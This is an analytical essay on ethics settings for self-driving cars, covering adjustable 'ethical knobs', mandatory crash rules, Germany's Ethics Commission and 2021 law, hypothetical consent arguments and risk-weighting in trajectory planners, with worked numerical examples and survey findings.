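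Contissa and colleagues' case for the knob is partly legal. A driver who kills several pedestrians by staying in lane to save his own life may escape punishment by pleading necessity. A programmer who writes the same behaviour into a car would probably have no such defence, because he is in no danger himself and has plenty of time to think. With a knob, the passenger makes the decision and his own life is at stake, so Contissa and colleagues think the defence may apply again. The passenger could still have to pay compensation, and they expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings.

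In real crashes, it is rarely certain who will die, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously. It sets the weight of the passenger's life between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by that person's chance of dying and takes the course with the lower result.

In an invented case, the passenger has a 0.3 chance of dying if the car swerves, and the pedestrian is safe. If the car goes straight, the pedestrian has a 0.6 chance of dying and the passenger is safe. With a weight of w for the passenger and 1 − w for the pedestrian, the expected harm is 0.3w for swerving and 0.6(1 − w) for going straight.

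| Passenger's weight, w | Swerving | Going straight | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | swerves |
| 2/3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | either |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.18 | goes straight |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.06 | goes straight |

The two are equal when 0.3w = 0.6 − 0.6w, which gives w = 2/3. At that setting the passenger's life counts twice as much as the pedestrian's, which offsets the pedestrian's double risk. If the pedestrian's risk were four times the passenger's, the choice would flip at 0.8 instead. An owner therefore cannot tell from a number on a dial whom her car will hit. To get informed consent, a manufacturer would have to put an explanation she could understand next to the dial, such as "At 2/3, the car spares you as long as the pedestrian's risk is less than twice the risk you would otherwise run."

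An extreme setting can make the car kill someone to spare its passenger a small risk. Contissa and colleagues imagine a passenger who values his own life 99 times as much as anyone else's. Swerving has a 2% chance of killing him, and going straight is certain to kill someone else. The car goes straight because the weighted harm of swerving (0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.02) is greater than that of going straight (0.01 × 1, or 0.01). Contissa and colleagues think the law would have to decide how much selfishness to permit, and that a manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal choice would be liable along with the passenger.

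Even a well-informed owner who turns the knob chooses only one number in a decision rule that somebody else wrote. Suppose a car must either go straight, with a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 0.6 chance of killing each of three passers-by. Adding up the risks gives 0.9 expected deaths against 1.8, so the car goes straight. But the philosopher Derek Leben has proposed protecting whoever would be worst off. Under that rule the car swerves, because the highest risk anyone faces is then 0.6 instead of 0.9. Contissa and colleagues favour adding up the risks. Someone who did not know which of the four people she would be would face an average risk of 0.225 if the car went straight and 0.45 if it swerved. They may be right, but the knob does not let the owner choose between the two rules.

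The owner can take as long as she likes to choose a setting on the knob before a trip, but once an accident is imminent, it is too late to change it. Setting the knob is therefore a form of advance consent, but only by the person who sets it. Contissa and colleagues suggest that a driver might want a different setting with a child on board. That child, or a friend getting a lift, would then be relying on someone else's choice about their lives.

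### Who answers for the setting

Lin wants passengers to know what their cars may do, but he has called adjustable ethics settings a "terrible idea". One of his reasons is that an owner who tells her car to put her life first has calmly decided in advance that somebody else should be hit, unlike a driver who kills a cyclist by swerving in a split-second panic. The owner may not know who the victim will be, but she is responsible for helping to pick the target.

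Contissa and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the knob restores the user's excuse of necessity. The disagreement depends on when the law considers the user to have made the choice. If she made it at the moment of the crash, she was in danger and may be excused, but if she made it when she set the knob, she was in no danger. Contissa and colleagues themselves hold that, because users set the knob in advance, they cannot excuse the car's behaviour by saying that they merely let it carry on. It is hard to see why the timing should count against that excuse but not against necessity.

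Nyholm sees the owner's responsibility partly as an advantage, because otherwise it may be difficult to hold anyone responsible for what a self-driving car does. That seems right up to a point, since an owner who wants the authority to choose the settings can hardly complain about the responsibility. But she has to know that she would be responsible. A screen that offered "protect passengers first" without mentioning possible criminal liability would leave out information she needs to decide. Some informed owners would prefer not to choose, and they would need an acceptable default.

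Nyholm reports that Lin also fears some owners would choose their settings on racist or similarly unacceptable grounds. The obvious answer is to leave out such options, as the ethical knob does by distinguishing only between people inside and outside the car.

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) treats every road user as having a claim to safety. The car estimates the harm to each person from the change in speed at impact and how vulnerable that type of road user is, then multiplies it by its probability. Each claim can also carry an extra weight, called a valence, based on what the public finds acceptable. A "moral profile" then settles conflicts between the claims. The risk-averse altruist profile, for instance, protects whoever has the highest valence, provided that the passenger does not face a severe risk. Many people could probably accept that profile,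 but the criteria listed for valences include age group and gender as well as type of road user. Evans and colleagues say that valences should not simply reproduce social bias, yet whoever chose the criteria would have more influence over who is harmed than any owner choosing a profile.

### When everyone protects themselves

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller object to personal settings even if every owner is sane, informed and unprejudiced. They argue that such settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if all act selfishly than if nobody does.

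As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each driver has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being alone in a car that must kill either its occupant or two people in another car. Each such crash involves two people in the other car, so the average driver also has a two-in-a-million yearly chance of being one of them. A harm-minimising car sacrifices its occupant, and a selfish car sacrifices the other two. The table gives one owner's yearly risk of dying in such a crash, in millionths.

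| The owner's setting | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-minimising | 1 | 3 |
| Selfish | 0 | 2 |

Choosing the selfish setting cuts the owner's own risk by one, whatever other people do. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is two, when it could have been one. Gogoll and Müller think that even owners who began with the generous setting would eventually notice that selfish drivers were taking advantage of them, and switch. Their solution is for the government to impose a standard on manufacturers, which Bracanović quotes in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

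The result depends on several assumptions. One is that there is more to lose outside the car than inside it. With one person on each side and equal risks, each person's risk is the same whichever setting everyone uses, so the dilemma disappears. Another is that drivers are about as likely to be outside the car that chooses as inside it. Someone who usually travels in a full car is at less risk under a harm-minimising rule, because hers will often be the car with more people.

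The argument also assumes that owners care only about their own survival. Some evidence supports this. In online surveys in 2015, as Contissa and colleagues report, people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in ones that protect their passengers. Bracanović adds a poll in which 64% would sacrifice a child to save themselves, a figure he takes from Millar and which appears to come from the Robohub readers. Better evidence suggests otherwise. In a representative survey in Germany, Krügel found that people were willing to take some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. The difference may be that this survey asked about degrees of risk in traffic, not certain death. Most of a car's choices involve degrees of risk, so the dilemma may be milder in practice than in the table. It would still exist, because generous owners would be taking on risk for the benefit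 of selfish ones.

Finally, the table includes no reward for choosing the generous setting. The higher premiums that Contissa and colleagues expect for egoistic drivers would change that. If an owner would pay $10 a year to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, a $15 surcharge on the egoistic setting would make the harm-minimising setting the better deal for her, though she could still choose either.

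Gogoll and Müller justify a mandatory ethics setting by hypothetical consent, arguing that drivers would agree to it because it makes each of them safer. Germany has since passed a law that prevents owners from choosing the crash rule, but real buyers seem less certain to agree than Gogoll and Müller predict. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) warned that people who put their own safety first might not buy cars programmed to sacrifice them, and in the surveys that Contissa and colleagues describe, most people seemed to disapprove of forcing such cars on everyone.

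That reluctance could lead to more deaths than the mandatory setting prevents. Suppose ordinary driving kills 100 people per million drivers each year and self-driving cars would prevent 80 of those deaths. In the invented example, the mandatory setting saves one life per million drivers. If it deterred more than about one buyer in 80, the extra deaths from ordinary driving would outnumber the lives it saved.

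### The pedestrian nobody asked

In the prisoner's dilemma over ethics settings, every player owns a car. A pedestrian shares the risk but has no setting to adjust. She cannot see how the owner of an approaching car has set it, has perhaps a second to react, and can refuse the risk only by staying off the street.

Bracanović states her complaint in the terms of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may use another person merely as a means. People often use each other without doing wrong. A customer uses a delivery driver to get a pizza, and the driver uses the customer to earn a wage, but both agree to the arrangement. Nobody can reasonably presume that the driver would also agree to be run over to stop the customer's car before it hits a truck.

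The market would probably make her position worse. In an example that Bracanović takes from Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, two companies each sell cars that eliminate 80% of road deaths. One company's cars divide the remaining deaths equally between passengers and pedestrians, and the other's divide them nine to one in favour of passengers. If there were 1,000 deaths to begin with, 200 would remain with either company, but the first would leave 100 pedestrians dead and the second 180. Buyers would prefer the second company because 20 of its passengers would die instead of 100. Customers can therefore choose an ethics setting by choosing a brand, even if the cars have no knob.

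The car's engineering can also overlook the pedestrian. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) observes that most methods for planning a car's movements either measure risk only from the car's point of view or assume that both sides face the same risk. When a car overtakes a cyclist half a metre away, the cyclist is at risk while the car's passenger is almost perfectly safe. The paper proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all the road users, and argues that a car's decisions must take each perspective into account. Such a planner would give more weight to the cyclist's safety, though the cyclist would still have no say in how the car makes decisions.

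Human drivers do not ask for pedestrians' consent either, so demanding it here might seem unfair. People who step into the road already rely on strangers who may save themselves first. But the law at most excuses a frightened driver for doing so, and that excuse does not extend to selling him a device that will do it every time. Pedestrians cannot negotiate with each car, so their realistic protection is a public rule that limits what any owner may choose. Evans and colleagues suggest that a car should never put people at risk who had no part in creating the danger. Under that rule, a car would never drive onto the pavement to save its passenger.

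Pedestrians have much less reason to object to an owner who wants her car to protect them more than the law requires. Nyholm suggests a middle ground, with general limits on how all cars may crash and some freedom for people who sincerely want to be more altruistic. An owner who would rather her car hit a wall than a child is giving up her own protection. She can't give up someone else's in the same way, so if her son is in the back seat, the car should not follow the same instruction without a further reason.

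### Fixed defaults with some choice

Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, also combines public limits with private choice. He draws on research into choice architecture, which studies how the presentation of options affects what people choose. People often keep a product's default setting, so the default matters a great deal. Formosa would have the authorities mandate the default and give users limited control over the setting.

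Suppose the law set the passenger's default weight at 0.5, which treats passenger and pedestrian equally, and did not let owners raise it above 0.6. In the invented case with the 0.3 and 0.6 chances of death, the car would swerve for every owner, because the choice flips only at 2/3. The owner's setting would matter when the risks were closer together. If swerving carried a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger instead of 0.3, a car at the default would still swerve, since the passenger's weighted risk of 0.25 is less than the pedestrian's 0.30. At 0.6 it would go straight, since the passenger's weighted risk would be 0.30 and the pedestrian's 0.24. Such a limit would let an owner favour herself slightly when the risks were similar, but she could not make a pedestrian take a much larger risk on her behalf.

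A cap and a fixed menu of settings answer several of the objections. The cap rules out extreme settings, and the menu rules out racist ones. The cap also makes the prisoner's dilemma less severe, although owners who cared only about themselves would all choose the maximum of 0.6, so the cap would become the real rule. Whoever set it would in effect be deciding how much more a passenger's life may count than a pedestrian's, which few legislators would want to debate.

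The hybrid is weaker as a way of obtaining consent. If most owners never touch the setting, they have not chosen it and may not know it exists, which was Millar's complaint about the defibrillator. Requiring each new owner to confirm the setting, after a sentence or two explaining what it means for people inside and outside the car, would easily meet that complaint. Confirming the setting would count as accepting a rule, but only the few owners who changed it would be choosing one, and the range is so narrow that the choice may not be worth the trouble.

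### Cars with no ethics settings

Tomislav Bracanović argues that personal and mandatory ethics settings both do serious moral damage, and that a car should contain no rule for choosing one human life over another. With personal settings, owners would mostly choose selfishly, use other people merely as means and increase the number of deaths. Mandatory settings would be impartial, but the state would take life-and-death decisions away from individuals and use some of them merely as means to save others. He thinks the wrong would be the same if humans made the decisions. He imagines a committee of experts that can freeze time before each crash and decide at leisure who will die. If the committee never consults the people involved, it treats them just as the machine would.

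Bracanović also argues that utilitarians, who judge rules by their effects on everyone's welfare, should dislike mandatory settings. He compares these settings to letting a doctor cut up a healthy visitor for his organs to save five dying patients. Most utilitarians reject this because people would become terrified of hospitals if they knew it was allowed. Bracanović thinks the public would likewise fear a scheme in which anyone might be sacrificed for crossing the wrong street at the wrong time, and far more people cross streets than have routine hospital tests.

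The comparison exaggerates the fear. People already accept a risk of random death on the road, and a mandatory setting would reduce it. Bracanović anticipates this reply and answers that hospitals could defend cutting up visitors in the same way, since it would improve the average patient's chances, but people would still be horrified. He does not claim to have shown that people would feel the same about cars, and says he aims only to identify the similarity. The similarity is also incomplete, because the visitor is in no danger until the doctor acts, whereas the passenger and the child at the tunnel are both already in danger.

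Bracanović admits that mandatory ethics settings would save more lives than having none. He would still prefer to do without them even if cars without settings prevented 80% of deaths and settings would prevent the remaining 20%. He points out that societies also refuse to torture kidnappers or buy and sell babies for adoption, even when doing so might save lives. If there were originally 1,000 deaths, his position would mean accepting 200 that the settings could have prevented. Nobody expects ethics settings to prevent that many, so the actual number would be far lower, but he would be asking people to accept those deaths for a principle that many of them do not share.

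A deeper problem is that a car without an ethics setting must still do something when it cannot avoid a crash. It might brake hard and stay in its lane. That behaviour affects who gets hurt, so it is a decision rule, even if nobody wrote it with victims in mind. Krügel makes a similar point about ordinary traffic, where cars distribute risk among road users explicitly or implicitly, and a simple rule such as hitting the brakes does not avoid the ethical questions. People in the German survey wanted cars to do more than avoid collisions.

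Braking in lane is simple enough for a company to explain in one sentence and for pedestrians to predict, and it doesn't require anyone to rank lives. It also protects people on the pavement, even when swerving there would save a car full of passengers. But in the tunnel case, a car that brakes in its lane and cannot stop in time kills the child and spares the passenger, as the egoistic setting would. The passenger may have strong views about that outcome, and someone would still need to tell her about it before she got in.

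## Germany's decision to fix the crash rule by law

The 2016 remark that Mercedes had to retract came from Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at the company, in an interview with the magazine Car and Driver. He said that if a self-driving car could definitely save one person, it should save that one, meaning the person inside. His reasoning was partly that engineers can predict fairly well what will happen to a car's passengers, but the people it swerves to avoid may still get hurt by what happens next. Newspapers reported that Mercedes would run over children to protect its customers. Daimler, which then owned the brand, replied that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that it had made no decision in favour of passengers.

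The correction withdrew one decision rule without replacing it. Buyers who had read von Hugo's remark knew roughly what the car would do, but if they then read the correction, they no longer knew.

Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues that neither a company nor a car owner may set the crash rule, because private people may make life-or-death decisions only in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake. Kirchmair also relies on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to take reasonable precautions to protect life, including on the roads. By the time of the Mercedes dispute, Germany's transport minister had set up an Ethics Commission on automated driving.

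### What the Ethics Commission recommended

Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the Commission, which included lawyers and philosophers. In 2017 it published a set of ethical rules. Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. Rule 9 forbids any distinction between possible victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, though under the rule it may be justifiable to program cars to reduce the number of injuries. The same rule prohibits people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved.

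Under Rule 8, a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. In German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide afterwards that he was not culpable. The Commission thought programmers could not turn such verdicts into general instructions in advance.

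The Commission also worried that if a programmer or the state settled the right behaviour in advance and in general terms, individuals would no longer decide for themselves in matters of life and death. It saw a danger of state paternalism here, much as Millar does in the tunnel problem. But its rules limit what programmers may do without giving passengers the choice.

The Commission's members could not agree on why lives must not be offset against one another. They cited a Constitutional Court ruling on hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would reduce them to mere instruments. But they noted that when a company programs a car, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the programming lowered every road user's risk equally, it would have been in the interest even of those whom a car later sacrificed. The Commission still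 refused to conclude that one person may be sacrificed to save several. It then said that minimising the number of victims might be permissible when several lives were already in imminent danger, but admitted that its experts disagreed.

Kirchmair considers the comparison with the aircraft misleading. Shooting down an airliner is certain to kill the passengers, whereas a car that swerves usually changes several people's chances of getting hurt. He cites a European Court of Human Rights ruling on the siege of a Moscow theatre, where the authorities used a dangerous gas against the hostage-takers. The court found that using the gas did not violate the hostages' right to life, because they had a real chance of surviving it. However, the authorities were trying to save the same hostages they endangered, while a car that swerves towards a cyclist endangers the cyclist to protect someone else.

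### What the law requires and leaves open

The Autonomous Driving Act took effect in July 2021. It requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if it must endanger one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. A decree of June 2022 added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule". When a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people, it must not treat those people's protection as less important than its occupants' protection.

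| Conflict | Ethics Commission, 2017 | German law since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A person or an animal | Protect the person | Protect the person |
| An old person or a child | No distinction | No distinction |
| A passenger or someone outside | Those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved | The person outside must not rank below the passenger |
| Five people or one, all already in danger | Saving the five may be permissible, but members disagreed | No explicit rule |

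The Mercedes rule outlaws the egoistic position on Contissa and colleagues' ethical knob. It does not determine what happens at Millar's tunnel, where one passenger and one child are in danger, because a car could treat their lives as equal and still sacrifice either one. It also forbids ranking the child below the passenger but not the reverse, so a manufacturer could apparently sell a car that always sacrificed its passengers. The Commission would surely have objected, because it held that nobody may oblige people to sacrifice themselves for others.

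The more serious gap is that the Act leaves open whether a car may hit one person to spare several. Kirchmair imagines a car that cannot stop and must either go straight into five people or turn and hit one. The Act's instruction to reduce harm might favour turning, but most German legal scholars interpret the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting one life against another. Parliament did not resolve this conflict, so the manufacturer has to. Kirchmair would prefer the law to protect the larger group, and he argues that a law meant to govern software must contain numbers.

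The European Union adopted similar wording in August 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles, adding that the car's strategy for avoiding or mitigating crashes should take into account how vulnerable each road user is. The EU wording doesn't explicitly choose between the five and the one either. When Kirchmair wrote, no American law dealt with such dilemmas. In Arizona, for example, a car whose driving system fails must reach a condition in which a crash is less likely, but the law doesn't specify whom the car should protect if it crashes anyway.

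Everyone who uses German roads bears the risk under these rules. The text is public, but nobody can tell from it how a particular car would treat them. Buyers can refuse the rule by not buying the car, but pedestrians can hardly refuse it. The country debated the rule for about five years, and adult citizens had a say through parliament, but children and foreign visitors did not.

### The argument from prior interest

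A parliament can bind people who voted against it, but defenders of a common crash rule often also want to show that everyone would have agreed to it. In traffic, arguments for this hypothetical consent are usually based on the interests people have before they know what part they will play in a crash.

In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016), Hevelke and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin defend having a car weigh possible victims against one another to minimise the number and severity of expected injuries. They argue that before any crash, people don't know whether they will be among the few or the many, so a rule that reduces total harm improves their chances. Gogoll and Müller, who used the prisoner's dilemma to argue against personal ethics settings, choose their mandatory rule in much the same way.

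Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, compare this reasoning to a model by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose a rule leads to N positions with utilities U₁ to Uₙ, and a person has a 1/N chance of occupying each. Her expected utility is (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/N, which is also the group's average utility. A purely self-interested person who knows nothing about her own position will therefore choose the rule with the highest average utility.

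To see when this works, imagine a city of a million people where, ten times a year, a self-driving car with three passengers cannot stop. It can stay in its lane and hit a wall, killing all three, or swerve and kill one pedestrian. Staying in lane kills 30 people a year, while swerving kills ten. If everyone walks and rides equally often, swerving cuts each person's yearly risk from 30 in a million to ten in a million, so everyone has a reason to want the cars to swerve.

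Now suppose half the population mostly rides and the other half mostly walks. The riders make up 90% of the passengers in these crashes and 10% of the pedestrians, and the walkers make up the rest.

| Yearly deaths per million people | Car stays in lane | Car minimises deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 30 | 10 |
| People who mostly ride | 54 | 2 |
| People who mostly walk | 6 | 18 |

The rule that saves 20 lives triples the walkers' risk. They would still benefit from it if their travel habits differed less from other people's. At the break-even point, they make up three-quarters of the pedestrians and a quarter of the passengers, and 7.5 of them die each year under either rule. The argument therefore holds with some inequality, but not in a city where poorer people walk and richer people ride.

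Even counting all the effects of self-driving cars, walkers have good reason to welcome the cars but not to accept the minimising rule. Suppose human drivers kill 60 walkers per million each year, and self-driving cars would kill 20, not counting the crashes in the table. Including those crashes, the total would be 38 under the minimising rule, but 26 if the cars stayed in lane.

According to Hevelke, the main problems with weighing victims include the danger of raising the risk for certain groups, unfairness, the use of victims as instruments, and bad incentives. In the usual example of a bad incentive, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and picks the one with a helmet because he is more likely to survive, which penalises him for wearing it.

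The argument also depends on where the ignorance comes from. Hübner and White point out that Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact about drivers, whereas Harsanyi imposes it to make the choice fair. Someone who walks to work and has never owned a car is not in fact ignorant, because she knows that in a crash she will probably be outside the car. If the ignorance is imposed, she has to set that knowledge aside. Kirchmair defends a common rule in this way, treating all road users as a community of shared danger and placing them behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows whether she belongs to the larger group or the smaller one. That is a respectable argument that the rule is fair, but it no longer shows that the rule is in the walker's interest.

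### Who counts as uninvolved

Hübner and White object that the same reasoning would justify the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer randomly picks healthy people for doctors to kill for their organs. The lottery resembles Bracanović's hospital example, but Hübner and White's conclusion is more moderate than his. They would still have the car minimise harm among people already involved in a crash, but would forbid it to draw in anyone else.

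There are two ways to decide who is involved. Under the first test, people are involved if they would be hurt if the car took no action. Under the second, they are involved if they have accepted the dangers of traffic, and uninvolved if they could reasonably expect to be safe. When a car on the road could swerve into the tables of a pavement café, a customer there is uninvolved under both tests, and so protected. A driver in the next lane is uninvolved under the first test, because the car will miss her if it carries straight on, but involved under the second, because she chose to drive. If the car is already skidding towards the café, the customer is involved under the first test but still uninvolved under the second.

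The same ambiguity affects the ban on sacrifice by Germany's Ethics Commission, which uses the word "non-involved". The Commission leaned towards the second test by tying involvement to creating "mobility risks". In the invented city, the ban would protect walkers on the pavement even when swerving would save three passengers. It would also make cars more predictable, but the city would lose the 20 lives a year that swerving would have saved.

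### Protecting whoever is worst off

Derek Leben accepts the idea of a fair bargaining position but thinks people in it would choose differently. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the car estimates each person's chance of survival under each possible action, then picks the action where the lowest chance is highest. If two actions tie, it compares the next-lowest chances. Rawls called this kind of choice "maximin" and thought self-interested people would use it if they did not know who they would be.

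Leben's rule gives pedestrians some protection, because small benefits to many passengers cannot outweigh a pedestrian's very high risk. But it can also lead to many deaths. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) describes a car heading for five pedestrians. If it goes straight, each pedestrian has an 80% chance of dying and the owner has a 10% chance. If it swerves, each pedestrian has a 10% chance and the owner has a 90% chance. Leben's rule sends the car straight, because the highest risk to any one person is then 80% instead of 90%. That leads to 4.1 expected deaths instead of 1.4.

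The philosopher Geoff Keeling rejects Leben's rule. He argues that everyone needs survival, but a chance of survival may not be the same sort of good, so Leben's bargainers are choosing between gambles. He also relies on a standard axiom about such choices, which holds that someone who prefers a good outcome to a middling one, and the middling one to a terrible one, should accept some tiny risk of the terrible outcome for a near certainty of the good one, rather than settle for the middling one. People do this whenever they cross a road to buy a newspaper. Someone who looks only at the worst case would never cross, so it is hard to see why self-interested bargainers would all adopt Leben's rule.

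The disagreement is a problem for hypothetical consent, because what people would "agree" to depends largely on how the bargain is described. Harsanyi's bargainers choose to minimise total harm, while Leben's choose to protect the worst off. Hübner and White think no such bargain can account for the special claims of bystanders.

### Why a hypothetical contract does not bind

Even if every philosopher described the bargain the same way, nobody would actually have made it. In 1973 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. A buyer cannot demand it for $100 on Wednesday because Dworkin would have accepted that price on Monday.

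The walker can say the same about the crash rule. She might have accepted it before she knew she would spend her life on foot, but she does know, and she did not accept it. For Dworkin, an imagined agreement can at best show that a rule is fair, and the fairness then has to justify the rule by itself.

Hypothetical consent can still be useful to a parliament, which needs good reasons for its laws and does not need each citizen's signature. But nobody can later treat it as actual consent. A pedestrian who would have agreed to the rule has not waived any claim, and if a car following the public rule injures her, she has as strong a claim to compensation as if she had always opposed it. A company that told her she had in effect consented would be making the same mistake as Dworkin's buyer.

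### Turning the rule into weights

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes open-source software that could turn a phrase such as "avoid and reduce harm" into numbers. The software generates many paths the car could take and calculates the risk each one would create for each road user. It then scores the paths, follows the one with the best score, and starts again a moment later.

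Risk is probability multiplied by harm, as in Evans and colleagues' method. The estimate of harm starts from how much the impact would change each party's speed, which depends on their masses, speeds and the angle between them. If a 1,520-kilogram car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 80-kilogram pedestrian, the estimated change is 47.5 km/h for the pedestrian and 2.5 km/h for the car. A formula fitted to American crash records then converts this into a harm score between 0 and 1, based on the chance of serious injury. It treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people in vehicles and ignores age and gender, as German law requires.

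The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind, provided that it has an acceptable alternative. As long as some path stays within the limit, the software balances risk against comfort and progress. If none does, it considers only risk, and scores each path on four principles:

- the average risk to everyone, which should be low
- the differences between people's risks, which should be small
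- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely
- responsibility, which reduces the weight of a risk to someone who helped to cause it.

Changing the weights on these principles can reverse a decision. Suppose a car is passing a cyclist on a road with a concrete barrier on the other side. The greatest possible harm is the same on both paths, and nobody is at fault.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference |
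|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Close to the barrier | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0 |

The car takes the path with the lower score. If average risk and equality each have a weight of 1, the path near the cyclist scores 0.011 and the path near the barrier scores 0.006, so the car moves towards the barrier. If the weight of average risk is raised to 10, the scores are 0.056 and 0.060, and the car stays close to the cyclist. The choice changes when the weight of average risk rises above six times that of equality.

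Hardly any layperson could work that out from a list of weights, but she could understand a sentence such as "This car will triple a small risk to you in order to cut a cyclist's risk by a quarter." She might then object that the total risk has gone up, from 0.010 to 0.012, just to make the two risks more equal. That objection is sensible, and she could raise it only because somebody described the case to her. A disclosure to the public should therefore describe cases like this one and leave the weights to regulators.

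Pedestrians would need to hear about the responsibility principle in particular, because few would guess that the software can discount a risk to them for their conduct. If it assigned a pedestrian a responsibility of 0.3 for crossing illegally, a risk to her of 0.010 would count as 0.007 in the average. Geisslinger and colleagues never let the discount reach 100%, and they give drivers a small share of responsibility for bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road. But they acknowledge that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. German law prohibits weighting by personal characteristics, but that prohibition probably does not cover a discount for conduct.

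Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated situations, with equal weights and without the responsibility principle. They compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the risk to its own car. The highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were markedly lower with the ethical planner, while the highest risks to the car itself were similar. In the simulated accidents, however, the two planners did about the same total harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of accidents. They do not recommend any particular weights and think a consensus among all road users should determine them.

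Some of the weights apply before the car plans anything. Software that recognises objects in camera images produces probabilities, and the usual practice is to accept the most probable answer. In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) give the example of an image that is 60% likely to show empty street and 40% likely to show a dog, which the usual practice would label "street". But if overlooking a dog is twice as bad as imagining one, the expected loss is 0.8 for "street" and 0.6 for "dog", so the car should act as if there were a dog. Treating all mistakes as equally bad is therefore also a value judgement, and Chan and colleagues found no explicit mention of the problem in the German or European ethics recommendations.

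Members of the public submitted 5,045 proposals for these costs in an online survey between 2019 and 2020. People who answered as passengers chose significantly different costs from those who answered as people outside the car, and the differences affected how reliably the software detected pedestrians at dangerous distances. A law that bars carmakers from ranking pedestrians below passengers in a crash may achieve little if the software is slower to detect pedestrians.

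### Whether people accept a common rule

The best-known evidence is now more than ten years old. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan report six online surveys of Americans from 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian. In the last, 393 people rated how likely they were to consider buying a self-driving car. The median was 59 out of 100 without government regulation requiring such sacrifices, and 21 with it.

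Those figures gave governments reason to be wary of requiring cars to kill their passengers whenever that would save more people. Germany's law makes a smaller demand, that a car not favour its passengers. The participants were also judging a product that none of them could buy, and Bonnefon and his co-authors cautioned that their reluctance might not last.

Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, tested how much people's answers depend on their place in the crash. They randomly assigned Germans to answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In each scenario, a car had to hit either an obstacle, killing everyone inside, or the pedestrians in front of it. People answering as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger and those answering as passengers the least, as a critic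 of prior interest would expect. But most of those answering as passengers would still give up their own lives to save two or more pedestrians. A further experiment, which hid each person's answer from the researchers, found no sign that people had only been trying to look good.

The results fit the Ethics Commission's rule only in part. With one life on each side, most participants wanted to spare the pedestrian. When Mayer and colleagues put more passengers in the car, opinion shifted towards sacrificing the pedestrian, in one experiment even among those who answered as the pedestrian. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) tested 189 people in Germany, mostly students, in a virtual car and found a similar conflict. Participants took victims' ages into account and were willing to swerve onto a pavement if it saved more lives.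 The Commission rejects weighing age and has at least strong reservations about swerving onto a pavement to save more people. These findings are evidence against claiming that Germans would all have agreed to the Commission's rules. They do not prove the Commission wrong, since a ban on ranking people by age exists partly to restrain majorities.

The 460 people in China whom Sui surveyed preferred a hybrid rule, under which the car puts its owner before pedestrians but saves the larger number when only pedestrians are in danger. About 77% said they would buy a car with this rule, compared with 56% for Leben's rule, 44% for one that always saves the larger number and 42% for a purely egoistic one. The hybrid may have been more popular because it appeared last in the questionnaire, after the flaws of the other rules had become obvious. It would be illegal in Germany because it puts the owner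 ahead of everyone outside the car.

People seem to agree more readily on general principles. In British workshops and surveys described by the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, there was broad support for protecting all road users equally and for not taking risks to save time or money. Workshop participants strongly suggested that the cars should always obey the rules of the road, but survey respondents preferred breaking a rule to injuring someone. These principles are compatible with German law, but they place almost no limits on the weights in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner.

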